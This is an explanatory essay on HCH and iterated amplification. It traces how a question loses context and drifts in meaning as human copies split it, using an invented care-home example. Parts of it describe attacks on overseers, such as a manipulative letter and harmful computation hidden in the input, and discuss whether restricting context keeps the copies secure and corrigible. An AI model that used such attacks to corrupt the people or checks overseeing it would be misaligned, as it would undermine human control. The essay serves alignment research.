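# Loss of context and drift of intent when HCH splits a question among human copies

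## HCH and why a question may change meaning inside it

HCH is an idealized procedure for answering questions, in which a person gets help from copies of herself and each copy can get help from further copies. The letters stand for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name is recursive, like the procedure. Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) reprints the post in which Christiano, an AI researcher, proposed the idea in January 2016. Nobody can run HCH, since it needs endless copies of one person. It matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend, because an AI system could be trained to imitate it. If the copies would give good answers together, a machine that learned to give the same answers would be useful.

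The copies work together only through written questions and answers. A copy far down sees the question that another copy wrote for her, but knows little or nothing about why it was asked. She may therefore work honestly and well on something that the person at the top never wanted to know.

### The recursion

In Christiano's definition, a man called Hugh has a question-answering machine. When Hugh asks it a question, it returns exactly what he would answer if he had the machine to help him. That imagined Hugh can also ask the machine questions, which brings in another Hugh, and so on down. The result is a tree. The person at the top is the root, and each copy working on one question is a node. A node who wants help becomes a parent by writing a subquestion for another node. The node who receives it and all the copies below form a subtree.

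It isn't obvious that this recursion ever produces an answer. Richard_Kennaway, commenting under Christiano's post, asked where it stops, and Vaniver replied that it depends on what Hugh does. If he passes every question on unchanged, the tree grows forever and no one does any work. If he answers what he can and splits only what is too complicated, the pieces shrink until someone can handle them. Vaniver gave the example of proving a mathematical conjecture. The top Hugh sees that he could prove it given three lemmas and asks for each one separately; the Hugh who gets the first lemma asks for three smaller ones; a Hugh on the third level writes out a proof. Questions that loop back on themselves are still a problem. Christiano agreed with a third commenter, cousin_it, that the definition then allows a whole class of solutions, and that ruling out a bad one takes work.

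Christiano says he knows no better way than HCH to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", though he adds that it has plenty of problems. His earlier Arbital essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*, explains what sort of judgment he had in mind. A person gets a question Q and a few days to work on it, with a computer, friends to consult, experiments to run, and an oracle J that instantly answers any other question. Let Rᴶ(Q) be the answer she reaches. The oracle reflects her considered judgment if J = Rᴶ, meaning that a few more days of thought, with the oracle's help, would only lead her to the answers it already gives. At least one such J exists, by Brouwer's fixed point theorem, if J may be random. Her view on how long a flight will take could then rest on her views of the weather, the crew and the congestion at the destination, each formed over days of thought.

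In the comments under the 2018 post, cousin_it asked what HCH could do with ten levels, ten subquestions per node and one day of thinking for each node, or about 1.1 billion person-days in total. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if nodes may use pointers (references that let a node pass on information without copying it out). cousin_it doubted this because one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. Either way, people would rewrite the question nine times between the root and the lowest level of such a tree.

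### Training a machine to imitate the tree

A version of HCH that someone could build needs a substitute for the human copies. For a prediction algorithm P, Christiano defines HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. This differs from P's prediction of what HCH would say, because the human in HCHᴾ can consult only P's own predictions. That generally makes the results worse but the system easier to implement. Rafael Harth, another commenter, builds HCHᴾ in stages. P first learns to predict the human's own output, then learns to predict the output of the previous stage, and so on. HCHᴾ itself is the limit of these stages, and reaching it would take infinitely many rounds of training.

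Christiano's doubt is about these buildable versions. He hopes that HCHᴾ would be as capable as P and agree with the person's enlightened judgment, but he calls it "unclear whether the system continues to reflect the human's judgment". He sees a tension between these hopes because a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to serve her interests. The loss of meaning is another reason for doubt, and it applies even to HCH itself, where the copies are perfect.

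Iterated amplification is a training scheme that aims at HCH. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe the loop in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A human H takes a question, writes subquestions, lets copies of a model X answer them, and composes an answer from the replies. X then learns to predict what this group would answer, and the cycle repeats with the improved X. At first X answers at random, so H has to answer on her own. If all goes well, X comes to approximate a vast team of copies of H. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) identifies HCH as the limit of this process when X learns by imitation, so the training has the right target only if HCH does what its user wants. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* treats HCH as a bound on what the scheme could accomplish with a human in charge. *Iterated Distillation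 and Amplification*, a guest post that summarizes Christiano's scheme, lists as one condition for success that the group of human and assistants stays as well aligned as a single assistant. If the meaning of a question is lost between H and her assistants, the group gives a wrong answer and X learns to reproduce it.

### What the copies share

A team of copies has advantages over a team of strangers. Christiano and colleagues note that copies of X, which are trained only to solve the problem in front of them, need no one to manage "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences". In HCH the nodes are all the same person, with the same values, education and habits of thought, though how much trouble this removes is disputed. But a node doesn't know why the root is asking, what she has already ruled out, or what she will do with the answer. The context of the question is whatever part of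 that knowledge affects which answer is right.

In the Arbital essay, Christiano holds the person and her surroundings fixed, so that each run is "the same two days unfolding over and over again" with a different question and a different oracle. For a given oracle, a node's answer therefore depends only on the words of her subquestion, not on anything else about the root's situation. If two roots start out identical, learn different facts during the task, and write the same subquestion, they get the same answer. If those facts call for different answers, at least one root gets a wrong one, however clever and well-meaning the node is. The node can avoid this by answering conditionally ("this one if she needs nursing, that one if she wants company") and letting her parent choose, but she must first notice that the subquestion is ambiguous.

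Many questions keep their meaning when HCH splits them. In Arbital's chess example, a player finds out whether white wins by asking, for each possible move, whether white wins from the resulting position, and that position contains everything that bears on the answer. Christiano and colleagues used questions of the same kind in their experiments. In one task, the model had to find σᵏ(x), the place where an item x lands after k rounds of a fixed shuffle σ. A hand-written rule, σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), turned a question about 32 rounds into two questions about 16. Answering those requires access to σ but not the reason behind the original question. The experimenters write that such tests "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

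In one sketch of a real task, a human choosing between two designs for a public transit system asks copies of X to compare the designs' usefulness, compare their costs, and search for risks. What counts as useful depends on the context. A design that suits commuters may do little for people who can't drive, and a node who doesn't know which group the city cares about has to decide for herself.

### Four ways to lose a question

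In an invented case, a woman asks HCH which of three care homes would be best for her mother, who is fairly healthy and dreads losing her garden. Northgate has the highest medical rating and a paved yard. Orchard House has a slightly lower rating and a garden where residents tend their own plots. Hillside is the cheapest, with no garden and the lowest rating. The woman sends out subquestions about fees and visiting hours, and another that reads, in full, "Which of these three homes is best?" The node who receives it looks up the medical ratings and replies "Northgate", though the right answer for this mother was Orchard House.

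The first failure was context loss, meaning that relevant context did not reach the node that needed it. The parent left the garden out of the subquestion while writing it, so the loss occurred before anyone had read anything. It would still have been context loss if the node had arrived at Orchard House by luck.

The node then took "best" to mean "best medically", when her parent meant "best for my mother". This is misreading, where a node answers a different question from the one her parent meant. Context loss made it likely here, but misreading can happen without it. Even if the subquestion had included the words "she can't bear to lose her garden", the node might still have looked for pleasant grounds with benches, when the mother wants soil to dig in.

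Suppose the node has settled on medical quality and asks another copy, "Which of these three homes has the highest medical rating?" The new copy understands the subquestion exactly as the node meant it, but her goal is now to find the highest rating. If two homes tie, she will break the tie by counting nurses, because nothing she has been given suggests that an old woman's contentment is at stake. This is goal substitution, in which a node pursues a stand-in for the root's goal because the subquestion names only the stand-in.

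Intent drift is the gap between what the root wanted and what the tree is working on, and it builds up over all these steps. Two levels further down, a copy may spend her day checking whether two inspectors used the same scale for staffing. Her parent and her parent's parent each had a sensible reason for what they asked. Ought, an organization that studied this kind of divided reasoning, describes the danger in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Each person does her best with the context she sees and "none of them take actions that locally look like mistakes", yet failures may go unnoticed because nobody sees the whole. A reviewer may be unable to mark any single step as the error that caused this kind of drift.

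### What a copy would remember about the garden

The example leaves out what the nodes would remember. If HCH copies the root as she is when she asks the question, every node remembers the mother and the garden. A node who read "Which of these three homes is best?" would probably guess at once whose future was at issue and choose Orchard House. This objection is a good one, and it holds for much ordinary background. People who picture the nodes as hired strangers overstate how much context a short subquestion must include.

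It doesn't help with anything the root found out after the copying. If the mother first mentions the garden in a phone call on the second day of the task, the copies don't know about it, because they all start from the first morning. Likewise, if one node learns while working that Orchard House will build over its garden in the spring, the others won't know until someone writes it into a question or an answer. HCHᴾ has a version of this problem, since P has only the information in its data. In his Arbital essay, Christiano imagines a predictor that works from a log of past questions, answers and observations, and warns that without updates to the log it "will no longer be aware of context".

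Memory also doesn't help with material that the root never read. Christiano and colleagues consider questions that come with something like a hundred-page design document, where the human looks only at small parts as she needs them. They hope that she can break the question into pieces that each depend on less and less of the document. Suppose the woman gives HCH a box of her mother's letters along with the homes' inspection reports, and the garden is mentioned only once, in a letter she hasn't opened, so no copy of her remembers it. A node will use it only if some copy reads that letter and sees that it matters to the choice of a home, and a copy whose subquestion concerns staffing has no reason to look. Pointers can give that copy access to the box, but she still won't know what to look for. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes a stricter design in which a node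 may see only a few words at a time.

Other nodes remember the mother but don't know that the question is about her. The same woman might ask HCH about a friend's uncle, or about a charity she helps to run. A node who reads "How many night nurses does a home with forty residents need?" can't tell whether it concerns the mother, the uncle or the charity, and the right answer for a charity with a tight budget may not be right for a daughter. Vaniver mentioned that Hugh could pass down "the whole stack trace so far", meaning the chain of questions that led to the present one, though the definition of HCH doesn't require this. He suggested it as a way to catch circular questions, but a node could also use it to see whom she is working for. It would make the messages longer at every level.

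Ought made this ignorance part of its research programme. *Factored Cognition* sets out to solve hard problems with "small and mostly context-free contributions" from people who don't know the big picture. Its practical proposals also use different workers instead of copies of one person. In the taxonomy, Ought suggests that several workers might take turns at a single node, with one working up to the first subquestion and another up to the next. Each handover loses whatever the previous worker had in mind, which Ought thinks is probably acceptable as long as workers can leave notes. A worker would then know about the garden only if someone had written it down.

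## How much context a subquestion carries

The node who recommended Northgate was given only seven words. Some versions of HCH would have given her more, such as notes about the mother or a way to write back to the woman who asked. Another version would have hidden even those seven words from her. The reason to show nodes less is safety; if the only goal were for them to understand their questions, they would be shown as much as they had time to read.

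### Bare questions and pointers

In the simplest design that Ought describes, a node sees the question she received, the subquestions she has asked so far, and the replies. In Ought's example, the first node has to multiply 351 by 5019 and asks "What is 300 * 5019?" The node who gets this question can't tell that the 300 came from 351, but she doesn't need to, because the product is the same wherever the number came from.

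The context a subquestion needs soon becomes too long to fit in a plain-text message. In a 2018 talk, Ought gave the example of asking why the protagonist of a book crashed the car, a question that would have to contain the book. Answers have the same problem, because a node who writes a long essay on architecture can't fit it into a short reply.

Pointers get around this. In Ought's notation, a parent puts square brackets around part of her question, and the node who receives it sees a label in place of the bracketed text. A node who receives "What is #1 times #2?" can open either label, or pass it to another copy without opening it. A node who opens a pointer to a book might see the first few sentences and another pointer to the rest.

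With pointers, the woman could ask, "Which of [these homes] would be best for [my mother]?", where [my mother] links to several pages of notes. The copy who gets this question can now learn about the garden, but only if she opens the notes and reads that far in the time she has, which is about fifteen minutes in Ought's designs. She also has to pass the notes on. If she asks another copy, "Which of [these homes] has the highest medical rating?", that copy can open the inspection reports but not the notes about the mother.

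Nodes can't alter the data behind a pointer. They can only return a new version. Ought chose this rule because it keeps a node's job easy to describe: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." If nodes could edit shared data, one copy's change might affect others far away in the tree, and it would be less clear what each node should aim for. But the agent that instantiated a node is her parent, who may be many levels below the root. If the parent has misunderstood her own question, a node who follows the rule perfectly will still help her answer the misunderstood version.

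Pointers make a large difference to what the tree can compute. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* sorts several alignment proposals by the hardest class of problems each could solve in principle. Weak HCH, which has only bare questions, reaches EXP, the problems a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with the size of the input. Strong HCH, which adds pointers and continuing conversations, reaches R, every yes-or-no problem that some program can settle in a finite time. These results assume idealized humans and perfect training. Ought points out that, with pointers, each node could carry out one step of a Turing machine (a simple abstract computer that works along a tape) while seeing only one spot on the tape. Ought concludes that if a tree with pointers fails at a problem, it failed to find the right program, because it could have run that program.

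This does not solve the original problem in the care home example. A tree that can rank homes by any standard will still rank them by medical rating if that is the standard someone wrote down.

### Strong HCH

In weak HCH a helper gives only one answer, while strong HCH lets the parent keep talking to her. Ought, which credits the idea to Christiano's post *Strong HCH*, separates creating a helper from asking her a question. The parent first creates a copy who has received no messages, and gets a pointer to her, @1. Sending a question to @1 returns an answer and a new pointer, @2, to the same copy as she is after that exchange. The parent can continue with @2, or return to @1 and put a different question to a copy who has never seen the first one. The parent can also include these pointers in messages to introduce one helper to another.

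Suppose the woman sends @1 her seven-word question and the reply is "Northgate, because it has the highest medical rating." The reason shows her that the copy took "best" to mean the highest medical rating. She writes to @2, "My mother is fairly healthy, and she dreads losing her garden." The copy has already read the reports and can answer quickly: "Orchard House, then. The residents there have their own plots." If the woman worries that the first answer has influenced the second, she can go back to @1 and start over with the full question.

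Follow-up messages can repair a misunderstanding only if somebody notices it. The follow-up works here because the first reply included a reason, which let the woman see the misunderstanding. If the reply had been only "Northgate", she might have thanked her copy and booked a room.

The node can also write to her parent. In Ought's example, a node asks which unit of measurement would be most useful. A node with the seven-word question could likewise ask, "Best in what respect?", and the woman would know. Several levels down, though, the copy comparing inspectors' staffing scales has a parent who knows only that someone wants the highest rating. That parent would have to ask her own parent, and the question would have to be passed up until it reached a copy who had heard about the garden.

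As a shortcut, Ought suggests letting a node look up the workspaces above hers, including all the questions and answers written there, so that she could find out what her parent was trying to do. Ought adds that this can replace a conversation only if the copies above haven't kept much in their heads. If the woman thought about a garden all morning but never mentioned it, the garden won't be in any of the workspaces.

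Strong HCH is hard to try out with real people, because nobody can save a person's state of mind and restart her from it repeatedly. Ought's substitute is again a series of different workers with written notes, so @2 would be a different person working from a transcript.

It is also unclear how much of the tree would be left. If a helper remembers everything she has heard, the woman may do best to talk to one copy for months and hardly divide the question. That would almost eliminate context loss, but a single copy would then have read all the material, including anything in it that could mislead her.

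### Meta-execution

In every design so far, a node at least reads the question she is working on. Meta-execution, another of Christiano's ideas, removes even that. Whenever a node would have to decide what to do next, a second tree of copies decides for her. The top copy in that tree sees something like "What should a node do in situation #1?", where #1 is a pointer to the situation. In Ought's example, when she opens the pointer, she gets a description of the question instead of its text, "The question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3". Opening #2 gives her another description, of a word that starts with letter #4, and #4 is the letter R.

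Suppose the seven-word question goes through this process. One copy opens enough pointers to see the word "best" and reports that it ranks things by some standard. A second copy, who sees only that report and a pointer to the remaining words, asks whether they state the standard. They don't, so a third copy asks whether anything in [the notes] might supply it. Other copies go through the notes in fragments, and one learns that [a person] dreads losing [a thing]. Another opens [a thing], finds the word "garden", and reports that it is a place for growing plants. A copy must then ask which homes have a place for growing plants, and another, who sees "residents tend their own plots", has to recognize that these plots count.

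No copy in this account ever reads the sentence "she dreads losing her garden". All the context is available somewhere in the tree through pointers, but the tree can still miss the point if one copy fails to ask the next question. A daughter who read the sentence would not need this chain of questions, though she might be unable to explain how she understood it. Any knowledge she has that works only on whole sentences is lost here.

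### Why anyone would restrict context

Christiano goes to such lengths because some inputs, which he calls attacks, might turn a well-meaning person against the people she is helping. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* gives as examples a misleading philosophical argument and a form of blackmail. A group of different people can usually resist an attack better than one person can, but HCH consists of copies of the same person. If an argument would persuade the woman to sabotage the search, it would also persuade ten copies of her who read it. Using several copies does help against random lapses, because the copies are unlikely to all lapse at the same time. But it makes attacks more dangerous, since each additional copy might read the attack, and a copy who is persuaded by it can repeat it in her own messages.

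Security amplification is Christiano's name for the problem of combining copies into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. His argument assumes we can measure an input's complexity. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack that works on one person, and k_0 the complexity of the most basic questions, which nobody can usefully split further. If k_A is greater than k_0, the group can take an input complex enough to contain an attack and split it until every piece is below k_A, so no copy sees anything that could corrupt her. An attack on the whole group has to be more complex than k_A. If such groups are combined into larger groups, the simplest attack should become more complex each time, until nobody could find one.

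Christiano lists what this argument needs:

- a procedure for splitting questions, for which he proposes meta-execution
- a suitable definition of complexity
- a reason to think that every question above k_0 splits into strictly simpler ones
- a reason to think that every question below k_0 is safe
- a reason to think that the group is corrigible if its members are, where a corrigible helper is one who helps the user and leaves her informed and able to correct what is done

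He says that his definition of complexity can't be the right one, but it shows how closely the safety of the scheme depends on losing context. He imagines producing questions at random, by any method that a person without evil intentions might think of. If µ(Q) is the probability of producing question Q, its complexity is k(Q) = −log µ(Q), so a question that rarely comes up is complex. Half the time, the method is to produce a random question and then pick one of the subquestions that arise in answering it. A subquestion that could have come from many questions comes up often, so it counts as simple.

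Suppose that each question has N subquestions and that Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that could lead to the subquestion Q′. Then µ(Q′) is at least (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …)/2N. So Q′ is simpler than each of its possible parents as long as no parent accounts for more than 1/2N of their combined probability. In other words, someone who reads the subquestion must not be able to guess its parent with much confidence. With N = 16, no parent can account for more than 1/32 of the combined probability, and Christiano calculates that each split must discard about five bits of information about the original question.

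His example is "When did [a] happen?" A node might ask this to find out whether an event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. The node who answers can't tell which, but the date is the same either way. "Which of these three homes is best?" can also come from many different questions, so it passes the same test for simplicity, even though its answer depends on which question it came from. Unless a subquestion is simple for another reason, for instance because people would often think of it directly, the argument for security requires that the node answering it not know why she is being asked.

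Christiano thought people could test directly how simple a question needs to be. Someone who writes a new test question every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, can write about 200,000 in a year, and ten people can write two million. He guessed that people hunting for attacks would find them ten to a thousand times as often as people writing questions at random, so a team could feasibly do the equivalent of searching 100 million random questions. He would be surprised if that search found an attack that worked on a careful, well-briefed person. He felt "pretty unsafe" about 10³⁰ questions and didn't know where between those two numbers attacks would start to appear.

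Splitting could help most clearly against a fixed phrase, such as three particular words that make the woman behave badly whenever she reads them in a row. If every copy reads one word at a time, the attacker can't just send her the phrase. He has to get the copies to put the three words together themselves, and they can make that difficult by varying their wording at random. A persuasive but bad argument is harder to defend against. Copies can ask whether [conclusion] follows from [premise one] and [premise two] without opening the labels for a while, but eventually one of them has to judge whether it does.

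### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers

In iterated amplification, the overseer is the person whose judgment the machine learns from. William Saunders noticed that people had two different kinds of overseer in mind, and named them in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. A high-bandwidth overseer gets a request in ordinary language and has between fifteen minutes and a day to read as much as she can. A low-bandwidth overseer may look only at inputs from a fixed, finite set. This restriction covers both the question she receives and the answers she gets back, though she can pass other material along without looking at it.

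Saunders used Christiano's guesses for the size of that set, which were that 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and 10³⁰ probably unsafe. Specifying one input takes about 27 bits in the smaller set and about 100 in the larger. Saunders converted these sizes into equivalent amounts of several kinds of input. The bits per unit in the table are derived from his figures or from the kind of input.

| Kind of input | Bits per unit | Units for 10⁸ | Units for 10³⁰ |
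| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixels with 16 shades of grey | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Random lowercase letters | 4.7 | 5 | 20 |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 13.3 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English text | 2.6 | 10 | 38 |

The first three rows are about right, but the last is probably wrong. At 2.6 bits a word, a reader could narrow the next word down to about six equally likely candidates, and a word would carry less information than one random letter. The figure is probably bits per letter, mislabeled as bits per word. In 1951 Claude Shannon estimated from the frequencies of English words that a word carries 11.8 bits, or 2.62 bits per letter. At 11.8 bits a word, the two sets allow about two and eight words. Predicting words from context lowers the number of bits needed, but even at five bits a word the sets allow only about five words and twenty words. A low-bandwidth overseer therefore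 sees a good deal less than Saunders's figure of ten to thirty-eight words.

Length is only a rough measure, however, because the set could include some long inputs and leave out some short ones. Christiano describes an overseer who can respond only to the billion most common queries. Those could easily include "Which of [these] is best?" but almost certainly not "Which of [these] is best for a fairly healthy woman who dreads losing her garden?" Such a limit therefore removes just the part of a question that is specific to the person asking, and the woman would have to supply that part through pointers and further questions, each common enough to be allowed.

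Because the set of inputs is finite, Saunders argues, someone could record what the overseer does with each one and then replace her with the list. At 200,000 inputs per person per year, 500 people could cover 10⁸ inputs in one year. So if a task seems impossible for any number of copies of a lookup table, it is also impossible for a low-bandwidth overseer. Whatever good sense she has must already be in her responses to those inputs, and the method for combining them has to supply the rest. Saunders thinks this changes the project from building a machine that learns to reason from people to having people work out explicitly how to reason, down to very small steps, and then building a machine that learns those steps.

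With a high-bandwidth overseer, much of that work can wait. A node could summarize everything relevant about the mother and the homes and give the summary to a sensible person, who might choose well without a theory of how to choose. Saunders says that people could build some version of this today, but he worries that it wouldn't stay secure as the number of copies grew. He also warns against finding the high-bandwidth version plausible and then counting Christiano's optimism as further support, because Christiano thought the low-bandwidth version was the most likely to work. Still, if nodes who can read whole pages can't solve a problem together, nodes who see only a few words won't be able to either.

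Short questions help with security, and Ought points out that they also make the work easier to automate. A program can store each response and reuse it when the same question comes up again, which happens often with bare questions. This works well for checking whether a list is empty, but if the woman asks "Which of these three homes is best?" about her mother in March and about a friend's uncle in June, she will get her mother's answer for the uncle. Ought wanted experiments to settle how much a node should see, and guessed that the right amount was at least slightly more than the one or two sentences in most of its examples.

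### How often a node can be right

A simple calculation illustrates what a node loses when the message to her has too few possible forms to distinguish the contexts. Suppose there are M equally likely contexts, each calling for a different answer, and the message can take only K forms. The node sees only the message, so she gives one answer for each form, and that answer is right in at most one context. She is therefore right in at most K of the M contexts, or K/M of the time. Guessing at random doesn't help, because it only mixes fixed ways of answering, each subject to the same limit.

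The charity that the woman helps to run, for example, has to place eight people in eight homes, each of which suits exactly one of them. The copy of her at one node receives the question "Which of these homes is best?" on behalf of one of the eight. She may remember all eight people perfectly, but the question is worded the same whichever of them her parent has in mind. K is 1, so she can be right at most one time in eight. If the parent always adds either "she is fairly healthy" or "she isn't very healthy", K is 2 and the limit rises to two in eight.

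Follow-up questions raise the limit further. If the node starts from the bare question and may ask her parent one yes-or-no question, the exchange can go two ways, so she can be right at most a quarter of the time. Two questions raise the limit to a half and three raise it to one, provided that each splits the remaining people evenly. If she first asks whether the person needs a nurse at night, and only one of the eight does, two more questions can sort the other seven into at most four groups, so she can be sure of being right for only five of the eight. She won't ask anything if she believes she already knows what "best" means.

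The limit applies to a whole subtree as well as to one node. If the message at the top of a subtree can take only K forms, the copies below it can't together distinguish more than K contexts, however much they write to one another. A copy at the bottom can get past this limit only if her question travels back up out of the subtree to someone who knows more, or if the message includes a pointer to the person's file and somebody opens it.

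A conditional reply, with one answer for each of the eight people, avoids the limit because the parent knows which person she is asking about. But the reply is eight lines long, which may be more than a low-bandwidth parent is allowed to read.

The same calculation applies to Christiano's five bits. If 32 equally likely questions could have led to one subquestion, and each needs a different answer to it, the node will answer correctly about 3 per cent of the time. If they all need the same answer, such as a date, the node can be right every time. The harm from restricted context therefore depends on whether nodes can find subquestions that need the same answer whichever question led to them. They will often have trouble doing this for a choice between care homes.

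### The brother's letter

Suppose the box of letters the woman gave to HCH contains the one that mentions the garden and another from her brother, who wants their mother in Hillside because it is cheap and he hopes to inherit. He knows his sister well, and his letter plays on her guilt so skilfully that any copy who reads it all will recommend Hillside and press the other copies to agree. Copies who read whole letters will learn about the garden but will also be persuaded by the brother. Showing each copy only three words at a time may protect them from his letter, but it makes them much less likely to understand what the garden means to the mother. The woman could ask one copy to read everything first and remove whatever is dangerous, but that copy would have to read the brother's letter to find out that it was dangerous.

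The narrow version may not be safe even from the brother. A tree that can carry out any computation can, in principle, carry out one that an attacker has hidden in its input. Each copy would perform a small, innocent step, and together they would do what the letter was designed to make them do. In a closely similar attack on computers, an attacker who can't add his own code strings together harmless fragments of the code already there. Copies who see only fragments would also struggle to notice the attack, since only the letter as a whole might alarm them. Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible to him but that meta-execution alone clearly couldn't work.

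## How a copy misreads a subquestion without noticing

Suppose the mother wrote in one of her letters, "I'm sure Northgate would be fine." Her daughter would know that this is bad news, because her mother says "fine" only about things she intends to put up with. A copy who sees "[a person] wrote that [a home] would be fine" would report that the person approves of the home. The copy could open the first pointer to find out who wrote it, but she would see no reason to, because the sentence seems clear.

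Wei Dai argued in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018) that nodes working on small pieces will make this kind of mistake all the time. Sending them more information wouldn't fix it, because they already have the knowledge they need but can't use it.

### Knowledge that works only on whole sentences

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano admitted that people can't split up everything they know how to do. Someone who has read many English phrases alongside their French versions learns to translate, but she may be able to access that knowledge only by translating something. Christiano credited the example to Wei Dai and proposed splitting such tasks anyway. Translation would get worse, and after enough steps the system might retain no knowledge of French, only advice such as to look in a dictionary. He called the person who remains an "impoverished overseer".

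Wei Dai thinks that the same thing happens to requests. Before a node can divide a request, she has to work out what it means, and she does this with knowledge she can't inspect. When he tried to describe how he helps someone, he could name the steps but couldn't explain how he carried them out. He builds a model of the person from everything he knows about them and about people in general, uses it to interpret the request, and then weighs the request against the person's values and their control over the situation.

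A commenter called zhukeepa had a similar difficulty with a very awkward friend who was looking for a partner. The friend carried slips of paper with clever replies and read from them when his date said something he had no answer to. Telling him to stop was easy, but it was much harder to explain what was wrong with it in a way that would keep him from making similar mistakes.

Wei Dai's next premise is that such knowledge responds only to the kind of input it was learned from. He compares it to the connection weights deep inside a neural network, which do nothing useful until the network gets an input like those it was trained on. A translator learned from sentences in context, and a helper learned from whole requests made by people whose circumstances she knew. If the helper gets only two words and a label, she still has her knowledge but can't draw on it. Low-bandwidth overseers are in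 this position by design. Wei Dai adds that nodes also have to split material that is too long to absorb in the time they have, so even a node who can read whole pages may lose some of her understanding.

A node in this position reads the subquestion literally. She answers the one meaning she sees and doesn't know to ask her parent what the question meant. Wei Dai points out that a person with a shallow grasp of a language often can't tell that a sentence has a second meaning.

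The premise about hidden knowledge is hard to dispute, since native speakers follow rules of grammar that few could write down. The premise about whole inputs is more a matter of degree. One commenter noted that a node still understands the word in front of her and can imagine sentences in which it would be ambiguous. But she isn't allowed to know whether she is working on one of those sentences, so she has to give the same answer for every text that contains the word.

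### One sentence, whole and in pieces

Wei Dai chose a sentence for its subtle ambiguity and asked Christiano to show how a tree would find its meaning. Slightly shortened, the sentence reads: "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still for long."

At first, most people will take the sentence to mean only that the class had a group of undisciplined children and some of that group were restless, while the others presumably misbehaved in different ways. But a teacher might also say it to mean that some children in the class were undisciplined and so couldn't sit still. A French translator has to choose between "certains des enfants indisciplinés de sa classe," which picks some children out of an undisciplined group, and "certains enfants de sa classe, indisciplinés," which describes the restless children as undisciplined. If the page is about a teacher's difficult first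 year, the translator may well write the second version without noticing that there was a choice.

Christiano's tree starts by cutting the list of words in two at every possible place. For each cut, one node lists the likely meanings of the first part and another does the same for the second. Other nodes take each pair of meanings, work out what they would mean together, and judge how plausible the result is. When the cut falls after "class", the first part refers to some members of a group, the second describes people who can't sit still, and together they give the first meaning.

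The second meaning didn't turn up. Christiano said that the tree would have to go "a lot deeper" to find it. He wasn't sure it could do so without either searching a very large database for similar uses or deliberately looking for nearby meanings that a speaker might have confused with the first. This was a quick sketch, and he allowed that he might have missed a grammatical route. But he knew he was looking for a second meaning, while a node who gets a list with one clear favourite doesn't know that anything is missing.

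Christiano also warned that working through the whole tree would be exponentially slow. Wei Dai's full sentence has 20 words, which can be repeatedly split in two, down to single words, in about 1.8 billion ways. But it contains only 210 different runs of consecutive words, so a tree that stored and reused its answers would require far less work. It can reuse them only because the node who interprets a phrase never learns what surrounds it.

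### Incompetent or misaligned

Christiano replied that a system which misunderstands its user in this way is incompetent but not misaligned. He calls a system aligned if it is trying to do whatever its user wants, even if it is wrong about what that is. By this standard, the node who recommended Northgate was aligned. Wei Dai had used "corrigible" to include the ability to understand the user about as well as a person would, while Christiano meant only that the system helps as well as it can. Wei Dai added a note about the difference to the top of his post. Christiano still called the post "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his best guess at how amplification could work.

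He first planned to make sure the system never works against its user's control. He then hoped to show that such a system tends towards good outcomes, because the user can keep correcting it. Finally, the system must be competent enough for this to work, and he thought Wei Dai's concerns mattered most at this last step.

This changes the consequences of a misreading, but it doesn't make one less likely. If the woman's helpers are trying to help, she can tell them that the garden matters and expect them to listen, but she has to notice the mistake first. She may well notice if the answer is "Northgate" and she has seen the paved yard. She is much less likely to notice that a copy four levels down took "fine" as praise, because she sees only a conclusion that rests partly on that misreading.

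Christiano had an answer for the most serious mistakes. zhukeepa worried that a well-meaning helper who thinks very differently from the user wouldn't know which actions to check with them beforehand. Christiano replied that simple reasoning about which actions are irreversible or use up a lot of resources would mostly be enough. A node can see that someone should ask before paying a nonrefundable deposit, even if it doesn't understand the mother. Asking would protect the woman's money and perhaps give her a last chance to reconsider. But it wouldn't have caught the misreading of "fine", because that was a small step in a report that committed nobody to anything.

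Wei Dai argued that an AI much worse than a typical person at modeling its user must either refuse any request that depends on this ability or make more mistakes than a human assistant would. Christiano didn't expect such an AI to be much more dangerous than a human assistant, since understanding the user is only one of many things that make an assistant safe. He also thought that by the time such a system reached human level, its understanding of people would depend mostly on the trained model's capacity and how the model used it.

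Saunders, who also took part in the discussion, didn't know whether any amount of context would leave nodes both competent enough to produce good results and safe from being turned against the user.

### Asking a translator

Christiano's other way to cope with the loss is to get the skill from outside sources. A tree that has lost the ability to understand French can learn when to consult such sources, including human experts, and can store what it learns for later use.

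Wei Dai objected that using an outside expert brings back the original problem. If the expert reads large pieces of text, something in them may corrupt her, and the system will then learn from a corrupted person, but if she reads only small pieces, she can't use her skill either. Christiano had already conceded part of this, writing that using outside information means trading benefits against risks, so the problem remains, although it may now be separate from the problem of training the system.

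His answer is fairly good for actual translation. A node can give a translator a pointer to the whole sentence, get back a pointer to the French, and pass that up the tree without reading either. Most sentences won't harm a translator, and if one does, it may harm only her.

Requests are harder to send to an expert than French sentences, which thousands of people can translate. A node can't pass along an interpretation of the woman's question unread, because the node has to understand it to decide what to ask next. It is also unclear who the expert would be, since hardly anyone except the woman can say what she meant by "best". A node could ask her, and probably should, but will think of it only after noticing the ambiguity.

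### Rebuilding the skill in small steps

Christiano also hoped that a large enough tree could recover skills that no single node has. He imagined translating in two stages, first from the source text into a representation of its meaning, then into the new language. To interpret a phrase, nodes would ask whether it is probably an idiom, which grammatical rule could have produced it, where similar constructions occur in a database, and what would follow if a given interpretation were true. He had tested the idea of splitting tasks this way by asking people to name ones that seemed hard to split and then suggesting how to split them, and he found it very hard to get stuck.

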